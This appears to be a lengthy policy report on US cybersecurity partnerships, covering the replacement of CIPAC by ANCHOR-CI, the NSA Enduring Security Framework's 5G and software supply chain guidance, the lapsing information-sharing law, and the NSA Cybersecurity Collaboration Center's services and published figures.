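Murray raises the objection that federal control could make the councils slower and less independent, and so less useful for frank discussion. She now runs a nonprofit that promotes industry-led coordination, so she has a stake in the question. A company may hesitate to criticize CISA in front of the official who can remove it. CISA also has a lot of other work. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, September 2026) reported that the agency was about to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams and was still setting up the new structure.

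Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, made a weaker criticism when she told Smart Cities Dive that she was concerned about ANCHOR-CI's limited terms. ANCHOR-CI lasts two years unless DHS renews it, but CIPAC's charter had the same limit, and successive secretaries kept CIPAC going for almost two decades. Still, the events of 2025 show that neither arrangement gives much protection against a secretary who wants to end it.

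The notice gives less detail about openness than CIPAC's charter did. Murray points out that it omits many of the charter's provisions, including those on ethics, record-keeping and membership lists. She expects CISA to include them in later bylaws. If it doesn't, people outside the councils will find it harder to learn who is advising the government, although they could still request documents.

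The new design offers the ESF fewer advantages than it offers the water industry. The ESF already brought three industries together, so it doesn't need a new kind of council to do that. Its main benefit would be regaining the exemption. In return, CISA would probably get a veto over the membership of a group for which the NSA provides the secretariat.

### Does the ESF still meet?

It is unclear whether the ESF is still active. The NSA still describes it as working under CIPAC, which no longer exists. In October 2026 the site map on the NSA's website listed the ESF and a contact form for it, as it had in March, but the ESF was missing from the menu at the top of the same page. It had also been missing from the home page menu in September. None of these pages has a notice that the group has closed or confirmation that it is still active. The missing menu entries are weak evidence that it has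 closed, since a web team may drop an item just to save space.

The latest agenda CISA published for the group appears to be from October 2024. The page that links to the agendas, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, has been in the agency's archive since the termination, with a warning that it may not reflect current policy. The meetings may have continued without published agendas, because CIPAC's rules were the reason for publishing them.

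After March 2025, the NSA could still legally have briefed the same executives or asked companies for their views one by one. But unless it had found another exemption, it could not safely have asked them as a group for joint recommendations in private. Since July 2026, a cross-sector council under ANCHOR-CI has been an obvious place for the ESF to resume that work, but CISA was still building the structure in September. Most likely, the formal panels paused and some of the contacts continued, though that is a guess based on the legal position and the website.

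### Did CIPAC protect companies from lawsuits?

Sources disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps the legal protections companies had under CIPAC. Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which HIPAA Journal said allowed executives to discuss incidents in groups "without antitrust or regulatory exposure". But FDD's brief states that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

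An unnamed former DHS official gave the fullest account of the supposed protection in CyberScoop's *Sources*, a January 2026 report on the plans for ANCHOR-CI. The official said CIPAC gave companies "one-to-many" protection, so that a chief executive could speak openly to several agencies and competitors at once. Other laws covered only conversations between one company and the government.

CIPAC's charter doesn't clearly provide this protection. The November 2022 version, in force until DHS renewed the charter in September 2024, exempts the group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and closes most of its meetings. It doesn't prevent lawsuits against a company over what its executives said in a meeting, or grant immunity from regulators or antitrust law. It allows the government to use what companies share "to further the objectives and intent of CIPAC". That wording doesn't promise that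 the government won't investigate, though a lawyer might argue that it rules out other uses.

The charter instead relies on protections in other laws. If another law already protects information from disclosure, or limits what the government may do with it, the company must mark the information as protected. The charter's examples include trade secrets, cyber threat indicators and "Protected Critical Infrastructure Information", a legal category for material that companies voluntarily give the government about the security of their facilities. An executive who mentioned an embarrassing breach without using one of these protections would have had little protection beyond the meeting being closed. A closed meeting leaves opposing lawyers less to find, but it does not give participants legal immunity.

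The disagreement may therefore be partly about what "legal protections" means. If it means the exemption from open meetings, FDD is right that ANCHOR-CI keeps them. The broader protection whose loss others regret seems to have rested on custom, or on a generous reading of the rules. If the industry had relied on real immunity for years, it should have been able to point to it in the 2022 charter.

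The loss of CIPAC could still affect what companies share. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health industry's information-sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had counted on CIPAC's legal protections when they discussed vulnerabilities. If a company's lawyers believed CIPAC protected it and now believe that protection is gone, they will tell its executives to say less, whatever the charter provided.

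### The information-sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The antitrust protection matters because competitors who meet to exchange information can look as if they are fixing prices or dividing up customers. Under the act, two makers of network equipment can warn each other about a malicious domain without that worry.

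The former DHS official was thus too pessimistic in saying that the act covers only talks between one company and the government. Its more important limit is on subject matter. Domain names and file fingerprints are clearly indicators, but a chief executive's explanation of why her company left a flaw unrepaired for two years is probably not one, and the ESF was meant to encourage that kind of conversation.

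The act was due to last ten years and first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods, with gaps between them. The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill, runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

A longer renewal has support from both parties and from the Trump administration's senior cyber officials. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long extension to limit how officials may press social media companies to remove posts. His demand stems from the past conduct of the agency CISA, which shares the act's initials but has little to do with the renewal. At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill.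 *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version contained one and the Senate version did not. It added that a possible change in committee leadership could alter the act's prospects in 2027, but the act expires before then.

It is also unclear what protects information that companies share during a lapse. One Senate bill would have applied the protections retroactively to the gap in autumn 2025, which suggests that its sponsors thought companies might otherwise be exposed.

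The interruptions have so far done less visible damage than the business groups' warnings might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. He would also like Congress to update the act's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. His account is only one view, and his members had chosen to share information long before the act lapsed. But it is consistent with the idea that companies with established contacts keep talking when their legal protection is in doubt, while companies considering their first exchange with the government have more reason to wait.

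## What guidance did the Enduring Security Framework publish, and who used it?

The ESF's first paper under its own name, *Potential Threat Vectors to 5G Infrastructure*, came out in May 2021. In a national strategy, the White House had directed the ESF to assess the risks of 5G, the latest generation of mobile phone networks. A panel of agency and company specialists looked at dangers from technical standards, the supply chain and the design of the networks (NSA, 2021).

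The ESF probably published its 5G guidance because 5G networks depend on equipment makers, cloud companies, integrators and phone operators, most of which were not in the ESF. A secret briefing can work when a handful of manufacturers can fix the problem, as with the BIOS. Secrecy also mattered less this time because the panel worked from existing unclassified research.

### How a panel writes a paper

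In the summer of 2020, the ESF brought government and industry experts together for an eight-week study of 5G. According to NSA and CISA's *Security Guidance for 5G Cloud Infrastructures* (2021), the group recommended assessing the threats, finding out which standards would improve security, and identifying the risks that 5G inherits from cloud computing. The ESF then set up a Working Panel on the cloud risks. The panel divided its advice into four parts, which the agencies released between late October and mid-December 2021.

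Agency and company staff write and edit such papers together, according to the Enduring Security Framework booklet. Kathleen Moriarty of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes recommended security settings for common software, took part in the 5G work. Moriarty (2021), in *NSA Guidance*, wrote that many of the industry experts had practical experience designing secure 5G systems. She also noted that the series refers readers to her own organization's settings. In the first part of the series, the statement of purpose credits only the NSA and CISA, and a footnote describes the industry members by sector, so readers can't tell which companies agreed to the text.

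A 5G operator runs much of its network as cloud software, often on machines it shares with other customers. The panel assumed that an attacker would get into some part of the network, so it advised operators to make every component prove its identity, preferably with a digital certificate instead of a password, and to log each access request. It suggested fixing critical flaws in under 15 days and others in under 60, but left the actual deadlines to each organization.

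### The papers from 2021 to 2024

The NSA and CISA list 21 ESF publications. Sixteen are papers, and the rest are the retrospective booklet, summary sheets and teaching aids.

| Date | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1 | Threats to 5G networks |
| Oct–Dec 2021 | 4 | Cloud systems that run 5G: containing intruders, separating customers, protecting data, preventing unauthorized changes |
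| Sep 2022 | 1 | Open radio access networks, in which an operator can combine radio equipment from different makers |
| Sep–Nov 2022 | 3 | The software supply chain, for developers, suppliers and customers |
| Dec 2022 and Jul 2023 | 2 | Network slicing, which divides one physical 5G network into several virtual ones |
| Mar and Oct 2023 | 2 | Identity and access management, for administrators and then for makers of login products |
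| Nov and Dec 2023 | 2 | Software bills of materials and open-source software |
| Jul 2024 | 1 | US participation in standards bodies |

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program. The idea became popular partly because of Log4j, a free logging component with a serious flaw that came to light in December 2021. Many companies didn't know whether they had Log4j because it was inside products they had bought. With an SBOM for each product, they could have searched for the name.

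Unlike the other papers, the paper on standards deals more with policy than engineering. In its summary, the NSA argued that the United States needed to help set global technology standards and to lead the work. The first 5G paper had raised the same concern. In 2024, the NSA reported that it had worked with others to stop Russian attempts to move work on 5G authentication away from the bodies with the most expertise.

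That paper seems to be the latest. In September 2026 it was still the newest item on the NSA's ESF news page. The 2024 booklet announced an assessment of edge computing (processing data close to where people use it), but the list of publications did not include one in November 2025. The ESF may have gone back to writing papers without releasing them, as it did before 2021.

### What went wrong at SolarWinds

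The ESF's most detailed public work is its three-part response to the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. The attackers got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished product, and made it add malicious code, so a programmer who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the product and sent it to customers as a routine update.

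Signing had worked for the BIOS, but it did not protect customers here because SolarWinds's signature was genuine. Customers were at risk if they had installed their updates, as security specialists tell everyone to do. The first guide in the series, the Enduring Security Framework's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2022), warns that such attacks undermine "trust in the patching systems themselves". The malware was hard to notice because it disabled some of the customer's defenses.

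SoS-VO's *ESF Partners, NSA, and CISA Release Software Supply Chain Guidance for Suppliers*, a summary of the NSA's announcement, reports that the ESF investigated the events leading up to the attack and concluded that suppliers needed guidance of their own. By then President Biden had ordered new security requirements for software the government buys, in Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. The ESF's guides were voluntary advice that also covered software sold to other customers.

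### What the guides ask of each party

The guide for developers deals partly with risks from a company's own engineers. An engineer who has a grudge, or debts that a foreign state can exploit, may know the code well enough to plant a flaw that colleagues will struggle to find. Engineers also build shortcuts for testing and sometimes leave them in the product, because removing them just before release could break something else. The panel wanted managers to have the product's weak points analyzed, with at least two independent engineers approving the analysis, and to hire or assign people to attack the product at least once a year. It also advised keeping the build system on a separate network from the company's offices.

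The Enduring Security Framework's guide for suppliers covers companies that deliver software, whether or not they wrote it. It makes them responsible for checking that the software they ship matches what the developers gave them. Suppliers should also tell customers about flaws and keep an unalterable copy of every release, which investigators can examine after an attack.

Customers have the most influence before they sign a contract. The Enduring Security Framework advises them to require an SBOM and a statement about the security of the development process, signed by a named official at the supplier. The supplier should also have to report security incidents and any change of ownership or foreign control. For example, a foreign investor might buy a U.S. supplier after the customer has approved its product.

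### One update, from the programmer to the customer

Suppose a vendor sells a network monitoring program to the company that makes submarine valves, and one of the vendor's programmers has just repaired a flaw in it. If everyone follows the guides, the update goes through these checks:

1. A colleague reviews the change, and automated tools scan it for known kinds of flaw.
2. The vendor's build system turns the source code into a program. A second system, isolated from the first, does the same job at the same time.
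3. The vendor compares the fingerprints of the two results. If they differ, it doesn't sign either of them.
4. Two people approve the release and activate the signing key. The key stays inside a special device that makes signatures without letting anyone copy it.
5. The vendor scans the finished package to see whether it contains anything unexpected, and produces an SBOM.
6. The valve maker downloads the update from an approved source and checks the signature. It also compares the contents with the SBOM.
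7. Its technicians install the update on a test system that resembles the real network but has no real passwords. They compare the program's behavior before and after, and hold the update back if they find a difference that the vendor hasn't explained.
8. After installation, the company gives the program as few privileges as possible, watches what it does and blocks connections it doesn't need.

The comparison in step 3 is aimed most directly at attacks like the one on SolarWinds. An intruder who controlled only one build system would produce a program whose fingerprint didn't match the one from the other system. To pass the check, the intruder would have to break into both systems and make the same change in each.

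It has two weaknesses. If the attacker changes the source code before the build, both systems will produce the same malicious program, and the vendor has to rely on the review in step 1. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because two untampered builds can differ when the tools record things like the time or a file's location. A vendor has to remove all these differences before it can treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering, which can take a lot of work on an old product. The panel classed builds that match exactly as an advanced measure, and told suppliers only that they "should consider" a second build system.

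The customer's checks are less certain to work. The signature in step 6 would have been valid, and an SBOM would probably not have helped much, since the malicious code was hidden in SolarWinds's own component and the company would not have listed it separately. Testing might have caught it, but malware can stay inactive at first. The panel knew this and advised running the program for "sufficient time", without suggesting how long. Blocking unnecessary connections looks more promising, because malware can't receive commands if it can't reach its controllers, and a small company can set up the block without understanding the program's code.

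A valve maker with two IT staff is unlikely to do everything on the list for customers. Having the vendor build the program twice would be better than having thousands of customers test every update.

### Evidence that anyone used the guidance

Few of the available documents show who followed this advice. In its booklet, the ESF takes credit for guiding NIST on software development, but it doesn't identify anything that NIST changed as a result. The guides mostly show NIST's influence on the ESF, which matched its recommendations to the numbered items in NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, completed earlier that year. ESF members may have helped NIST with its drafts, but the guides aren't evidence of that.

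The same is true of government purchasing. The customers' guide tells buyers to put new federal procurement provisions into their contracts, so the panel was helping to apply rules that others had written. The NSA describes the December 2023 paper on open-source software as building on a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. Neither paper is evidence that an agency turned ESF advice into a requirement.

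Moriarty expected cloud security to improve as more providers met the ESF's recommendations. She predicted this before the agencies had released the last of the four parts of the 5G guidance, and she named no provider that already met the recommendations.

Adoption would also be hard to recognize from outside. A vendor that sets up a second build system may have got the idea from the ESF, from NIST or from SLSA, an industry scheme of security levels for software that the ESF guides also use. A contract or procurement rule that cited the customers' guide by name would be much better evidence.

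It is also unclear whether the government still recommends the older papers, though their technical advice may still be good. CISA has archived *Security Guidance for 5G Cloud Infrastructures*, its web page for the four-part series, with a warning that archived material may not reflect current policy.

### Is agreed advice worth having?

Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers, bluntly criticized the developers' guide. Its reviewer thought most developers probably wouldn't read a 64-page PDF with two pages of acronyms, and pointed to shorter documents that had influenced the profession, such as a list of the ten main security risks in web applications. The ESF may have recognized the problem, because it issued a summary sheet with the suppliers' guide two months later.

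The guides are long, and much of their content wasn't new. The developers' guide lists eight other descriptions of secure development, from bodies including NIST, Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University. The panel called its series a "compendium", so it presumably meant to collect existing good practice rather than invent any. The guides are also "advisory in nature", so nobody has to follow them. By contrast, the NSA can issue binding directives for national security systems, and it issued three in fiscal 2024 in addition to its emergency directives.

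The case for the papers is that competitors and government agencies agreed on them. Morgan Adamski, then head of the CCC, correctly argued in Security Magazine's *NSA, CISA release final 5G Cybersecurity Guidance* (2021) that no single organization could secure data in a network as large as 5G's cloud systems, which is a reason for cooperation in general. Agreement also has a more practical use in negotiations. If the valve maker asks a large vendor to build its software twice, the vendor may reply that nobody does this. The valve maker can then show it a document that the NSA, CISA and people from the vendor's own industry wrote together, which makes it harder for the vendor to call the request unreasonable.

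This argument would be stronger if the guides named the companies, since a customer could then ask why a vendor didn't follow a practice it had endorsed. Agreement may also have weakened the advice. One would expect phrases like "should consider" from a group in which some members would find a measure expensive, though the panel may have been allowing for differences between products. The guides for suppliers and customers seem more useful than the one for developers, who already had plenty of good advice on writing safer code. The supplier and customer guides deal with what companies can reasonably demand of each other, and agreement between the two sides helps with that.

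### How ESF papers differ from NSA advisories

The NSA released 43 public reports in fiscal 2024, most of them with other US agencies and foreign allies. Four ESF papers came out that year. The NSA classed at least three of them as technical reports, one of its standard types, so the total probably includes the ESF papers, which would make up about a tenth of it.

The ESF's supply chain guides are meant for someone deciding how to build or buy software over the next few years, while an advisory usually warns about a particular attacker or flaw. In May 2023, for example, the NSA and its partners described how the Chinese group Volt Typhoon avoided detection by using tools already present on its victims' computers. A February 2024 warning added that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in a crisis, and a technical report released with it explained how to detect such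 use of existing tools. An engineer at a water utility could use these documents to start searching her records the same day. The ESF guides would give her little immediate help, but their advice should stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on who the attacker is or which tools he currently uses.

The NSA also publishes general advice without the ESF, including ten strategies for cloud security in 2024. The two kinds of guidance can cover the same subjects, but companies help write the ESF's.

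The ESF's papers make much less visible use of the NSA's intelligence than the Volt Typhoon advisories, which told readers what a foreign state was doing inside American networks, something few organizations could have known. The first 5G paper relied on unclassified research, and the supply chain guides consist mainly of established engineering practice. The ESF describes its work as "intelligence-driven", and secret information may well have helped it choose its subjects, but readers of the public papers cannot check this.

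## How does the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center work?

The CCC deals with intruders who may already be inside a company's network, so its analysts exchange messages with large companies every day. An ESF panel, by contrast, takes months or years to agree on its advice. The CCC also gives smaller defense contractors free security services, most of which require little discussion.

### Why the NSA reorganized its defenders

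The NSA had tried before to get its spies and defenders to work together. In 2016 it confirmed that it would merge its cyber espionage group with the group that protected domestic networks (Fortune, 2016). Current and former officials still consider that merger a failure that created more confusion, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026).

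The Cybersecurity Directorate followed in October 2019. It effectively replaced an office that had spent decades protecting the government's own sensitive networks and had helped companies when they asked, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The new directorate concentrated at first on defense contractors and the security of weapons, according to UPI (2019). Anne Neuberger, who ran it, described its focus as "operationalizing intelligence", which in practice meant getting secrets to people who could act on them while they were still useful. The Record's *NSA cyber directorate gets new acting leadership* mentions widespread concern at the time that the United States was too reluctant to share intelligence about foreign digital threats.

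The directorate still needed a way to talk to companies. Morgan Adamski, the CCC's chief in its early years, explained in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that the NSA had usually passed its warnings through other agencies. She wanted the agency's experts to speak directly with the people defending company networks, because "the conversation is really where the value is." An analyst who sends a domain name through another agency may never hear that a company had already seen it, along with a suspicious file.

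The CCC opened in December 2020 in an ordinary business park, but much of the daily contact happens in unclassified chat channels. About three years later it had 350 of them, some for a single company and others for many companies in one sector. The NSA uses whichever program the company prefers, including Microsoft Teams, Slack and Amazon Chime, because some companies forbid their staff to use certain ones.

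Before posting anything, NSA staff decide which companies could do the most with the information, based on each company's skills, what it can see and how many customers it has. They then pick out the details a defender can use, lower their classification as far as possible and send them to the right channel. Adamski called moving information out of a classified system "a risky decision", but thought the results justified it.

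She also told SIGNAL Media that sharing now took minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a large improvement, but the only evidence for it is the word of the person in charge. The complaints about late information in the GAO's 2023 survey don't show whether she is right, because they concerned the whole government.

### From a company's tip to a warning or a patch

The CCC trades findings mainly with large defense contractors, security vendors, and cloud and internet providers. Adamski's first priority was the biggest security companies, because a company that learns of a new attack can protect all its customers at once. For example, once a security vendor adds a malicious file's fingerprint to its product, the product can block that file at a hospital that doesn't work with the CCC. Rob Joyce, who then led the Cybersecurity Directorate, said in Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration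 With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors* that combining contractors' information with signals intelligence had led to "some pretty big activities to disrupt at scale".

Suppose a cloud provider notices that one rented server is trying the same trick against the firewalls of nine customers. The server could belong to a criminal, a foreign spy or a researcher doing a survey. An exchange with the CCC might then go like this:

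1. The provider posts the server's address and a description of the trick in its channel.
2. An NSA analyst searches the agency's foreign intelligence for the address. She finds that a hacking group she follows has rented this server and four others.
3. She can't reveal how the NSA knows this, but she can probably share the four other addresses and say that a foreign state is behind them.
4. The provider searches its records for those addresses and finds two more targets, one of them a defense contractor.
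5. If the trick depends on a known flaw, the CCC warns contractors that use the same firewall to install the existing patch. If nobody has reported the flaw before, the NSA tells the firewall's maker, which has to write a patch.

The NSA needed the provider's tip because it cannot see into domestic company networks. Bailey Bickley, the center's chief of defense industrial base defense, told ClearanceJobs that the agency "rightly" lacks that view.

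The NSA reports a similar real case in its review of fiscal 2024. Tips from several companies helped the agency discover hackers scanning contractors' networks for systems with a known vulnerability. The CCC notified the contractors before anyone had detected a break-in. Further work with companies uncovered more of the servers and methods used by the attackers, whom the NSA describes as sponsored by China. That same year, a security company shared intelligence about a campaign to deceive contractors' employees, and the CCC warned the targeted companies.

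General Nakasone said the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had enabled the NSA and private analysts to stop known Chinese government hackers from breaching a defense company in 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023). The report does not name the company or explain how the hackers were stopped, so an outsider can't tell how close they came to succeeding.

### The Exchange flaws and Volt Typhoon

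Some of the information the CCC shares with companies comes from the NSA itself. In 2021 the center disclosed several vulnerabilities to the makers of the affected products, including five critical ones in Microsoft Exchange (NSA, 2021). The agency presents this as an example of its own vulnerability research, which it does because military and intelligence systems use so many commercial products. Microsoft then had to write the patches for Exchange, and its customers had to install them. The agency doesn't credit any other company with a part in the work, or connect these flaws with the ones that attackers had exploited in Exchange earlier that year.

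This example probably had the widest benefit, since a patch protects every customer who installs it, including those with no connection to defense. The CCC itself mattered least here, because an agency can report a flaw to Microsoft without a chat channel or an office in a business park.

The Volt Typhoon case depended more on cooperation. The NSA's review credits "NSA and industry partners" with identifying the group's quiet intrusions into American infrastructure in 2023. It doesn't name the partners or explain who noticed the intruders first, so the NSA's share of the discovery is unclear. That May, the NSA issued a joint warning with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

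Volt Typhoon shows why a conversation with a company can be more useful than a list of indicators. The group used tools already installed on its victims' computers, so there was often no malicious file to fingerprint. A company had to notice a normal program doing something odd, such as an administrator's tool running when no administrator was at work. The company knows best what is normal on its own network, but it may dismiss one strange event. An NSA analyst who has seen the same sequence elsewhere can tell the company that the event deserves a closer look.

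The CCC later helped one company discover a Volt Typhoon hacker targeting another, an American security firm that supplied software to the military. Compromising a supplier could give an intruder access to its customers, as it did in the SolarWinds attack. The NSA doesn't reveal what help it gave or whether the hacker got in.

### Protective DNS, one query at a time

A machine shop with no security staff can't take part in exchanges like these, but it can use the CCC's free services. About three years after the center opened, more than 90% of the companies enrolled in those services were small or medium-sized, according to SIGNAL Media. The NSA offered three services at first and added automated penetration testing in fiscal 2024.

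Protective DNS is the filter against malicious domains. DNS, the Domain Name System, works like the internet's phone book. People and programs use names, but computers need numerical addresses to reach each other. When an employee of the submarine valve maker clicks on a link, her computer first sends the domain name to a server called a resolver, which looks up the address. This lookup is a query. The resolver often belongs to the company's internet provider, but a company that enrolls with the CCC sends its queries to the protective service, which handles each one as follows:

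1. The service receives the name before the employee's computer has made any contact with the site.
2. It compares the name with lists of known malicious domains, to which the NSA adds its own intelligence.
3. If the name isn't on a list, the service returns the address and the page opens as usual.
4. If the name is on a list, the service blocks the connection, so the computer never reaches the site.

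The same check can stop malware that is already on a computer, since malware often looks up a domain to get instructions. A blocked query is also a reason to investigate, because a computer that looks up a hacking group's domain in the middle of the night is probably infected.

The filter is cheap to use and covers every employee, including careless ones, but it checks only domain names. An attacker can evade it by switching to a new domain, or by writing a numerical address into the malware so that no lookup takes place. A laptop may also lose protection when it uses a different resolver, such as a hotel's. And an intruder inside one enrolled company could look up his own domains to learn which ones the NSA knew about, which gives the agency another reason to hold back its most sensitive discoveries.

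Commercial security companies sell similar filters, so the NSA's contribution depends on what it adds to the lists. For a group of more than 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, the NSA reported that its program had blocked over 3.4 million threats, 3.2 million of which came directly from its own indicators. The figures don't show how many of the same domains a commercial filter would have caught.

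### The other three services

Attack surface management checks the equipment that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a company's website, mail server or remote login page, for known flaws and careless settings. The company then receives its own report, which ranks the problems by how serious they are and whether attackers are already exploiting them, according to *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services*, a leaflet from the Defense Department's cyber crime center, DC3. Knowing which flaws are being exploited is more useful to a small company, because two IT employees with forty flaws to repair should usually start with one that attackers are already using, even if another has a higher severity score.

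The report lists weaknesses, but the company has to fix them. If the valve maker has an old remote-access device that its staff are afraid to switch off, the service can flag it every month without making the company safer.

Threat intelligence collaboration is the service for small contractors that comes closest to what large companies receive. The NSA shares nonpublic information about threats to the defense industry, and companies can ask its analysts specific questions. For instance, the valve maker might ask about an email that seems to come from a shipyard's purchasing department and requests that drawings be sent to a new address. An analyst may recognize it as part of a wider campaign. A company needs someone who knows enough to ask, so the firms with the weakest security are likely to use this service least.

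Autonomous penetration testing checks the company's network from the inside. A penetration test is an attack that the owner has authorized to find weaknesses. Specialists normally do much of the work by hand, which makes it expensive for a small firm, so the CCC's service uses AI to automate it. The company runs the test on its internal systems, reads the list of weaknesses and repairs what it can. It then runs the test again to confirm that the repairs worked, since it is easy to miss a server when installing a patch.

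An internal test also complements the external scan. An attacker who has tricked an employee into giving up a password no longer needs a vulnerability in the company's website, and an internal test can show how far he could get from that employee's computer.

The NSA says that in a small pilot, the companies found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities on their internal networks and quickly resolved thousands of the most serious ones. These numbers are plausible because a patch missing from hundreds of computers can count as hundreds of vulnerabilities. The agency did not report how many companies took part or how many serious flaws remained, so the pilot shows that the tool finds problems but reveals little about how safe the companies were afterwards.

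### The warning to transport companies

In fiscal 2024 the CCC extended its support to more than 50 companies that carry cargo for the US military by sea, land and air. The NSA found that several of them were running software with known vulnerabilities, and that hackers were trying to exploit those flaws. A successful attack could have let the hackers run their own programs on the companies' networks. The NSA alerted the companies at once. Within hours they had patched the software and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

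According to the NSA, the agency found the weak systems and knew about the attackers, and the transport companies fixed the systems and checked their own networks. The software makers must already have written the patches. The NSA doesn't mention a tip from another company, although one could have helped it spot the attackers.

Of the cases in the review, this one gives the best idea of what the CCC can do for an ordinary contractor. The vulnerabilities were public, and the companies could have patched them without the NSA, but a busy IT department has many patches to install, and the agency could tell it which were urgent. The reported good outcome deserves little weight, because the account comes only from the NSA, which does not name the companies, and a few hours is a short time to rule out a careful intruder.

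### Leadership, staff and services since 2025

This work depends on experienced people, and the NSA lost many of them in 2025. General Timothy Haugh, who led both the agency and Cyber Command, lost his job in April. Lieutenant General William Hartman then ran both on an acting basis until the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd by 71 votes to 29 in March 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Gen. Joshua Rudd confirmed as NSA, Cyber Command head*, 2026). The Cybersecurity Directorate's top leaders left early in 2025, and it had acting heads for more than a year.

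In June 2026 the agency named David Imbordino permanent chief of the directorate, with Holly Baroody as his deputy. It chose Bruce Jones, a longtime NSA technical and operational leader, to head the CCC. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* and Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) both cite unnamed sources for the appointments.

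By December 2025 the NSA had also lost about 2,000 people, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Nextgov/FCW because the agency had not announced the reduction. The agency dismissed some of them, while others left voluntarily or accepted offers to resign and stay on the payroll for a while. The size of the workforce is classified, but a 2024 Maryland state document estimated it at around 39,000 civilian and military employees, which would make the loss about 5%.

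None of these reports says how many people left the CCC. The departures would probably hurt its exchanges with large companies more than the DNS filter and the automated tests, which can continue with a smaller staff, at least for a time. The exchanges rely on analysts who know a hacking group well and whom companies trust, and an agency can't replace such people quickly. In May 2026 the NSA's executive director, Darren Turner, said the center was working with 1,900 private organizations, well above the 2024 total. This shows that companies kept joining, but each may be getting less of an analyst's time.

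A larger change began in September 2026, when Rudd told staff that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates. The centers cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expected them to be fully working by January 2027 but did not know what would happen to the CCC. It seems to fit best in the cybersecurity center, though its AI security staff might move to the new AI center. Rudd's team also wants intelligence to reach military customers faster, which could leave analysts with less time to work with companies.

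One current and one former official told Matishak that the agency's leaders know the speed of the change will "break things". But Nakasone, who created the directorate that is now disappearing, said the reorganization was probably necessary and that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026). By November the NSA was recruiting again, according to *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (Intelligence Online, 2026).

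The services seem to have survived so far. In April 2026 the CCC's page on the NSA website still offered all four free of charge and described the penetration testing as "continuous". In early December, about two months after Rudd's 30-day deadline for starting the new structure, the site's menu still listed the center and its services for contractors. Contractors can probably still enroll, but the website doesn't show how quickly an analyst will answer their questions.

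## What do the published numbers show?

Most of the numbers the NSA has published about the CCC count activity, such as how many companies joined or how often they exchanged information with analysts. They don't measure whether hackers broke into enrolled contractors less often than similar companies that hadn't enrolled. A center can exchange a lot of information without preventing many break-ins, because some tips are far more useful than others.

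The NSA's yearly cybersecurity reviews cover the center's first four years. In the first, the NSA (2021) reported that the center had grown from fewer than ten partners to more than 110 in twelve months.

| Review | Partners | Companies using free services | Exchanges in the year | DNS blocks since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 110 | 40 | "thousands" (probably about 5,000) | 6.5 million |
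| 2022 | over 300 | over 150 | over 10,000 | about 400 million |
| 2023 | over 750 | over 600 | about 30,000 | 10 billion |
| 2024 | over 1,300 | 1,000 | about 35,000 | no total |

Two of the exchange figures are estimates. The 2021 figure is half the 2022 total, because the NSA (2022) reported that exchanges had doubled. The 2023 review gives no figure, so the table uses an estimate that Morgan Adamski, then the center's chief, gave SIGNAL Media about three years after the center opened. Her estimate may cover a slightly different twelve months.

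The series appears to have stopped with fiscal 2024. Neither the cybersecurity news that the NSA posted between September 2025 and October 2026 nor its press releases on the subject include a review of fiscal 2025. A review of fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, could still appear. The only later total is the 1,900 private organizations that the agency's executive director mentioned in May 2026, and it is unclear whether that figure measures the same thing as the totals in the earlier reviews.

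### Who counts as a partner?

The NSA wrote in its 2021 review that the center started with "less than 10" partners, and in its 2024 review that it had grown from "just one". Both can be true if the first company joined early in 2020 and a few more had followed by November.

More importantly, the NSA has been unclear about whether a company becomes a partner by signing up for a free service. In May 2024 the NSA (2024) wrote that more than 1,000 "industry partners", including both major service providers and small businesses, had signed up for the center's services. Two months earlier, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Adamski had told a conference that the center had over 1,000 partners "that we talk to 24/7". Adamski's description can't apply to a machine shop whose only link to the NSA is a DNS filter.

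The growth figures suggest that the partner total includes companies that use the services. Between the 2022 and 2023 reviews, the number of partners and the number of companies using the services each rose by about 450. The figures are rounded, so the match could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that nearly all the new partners that year were companies signing up for the free services.

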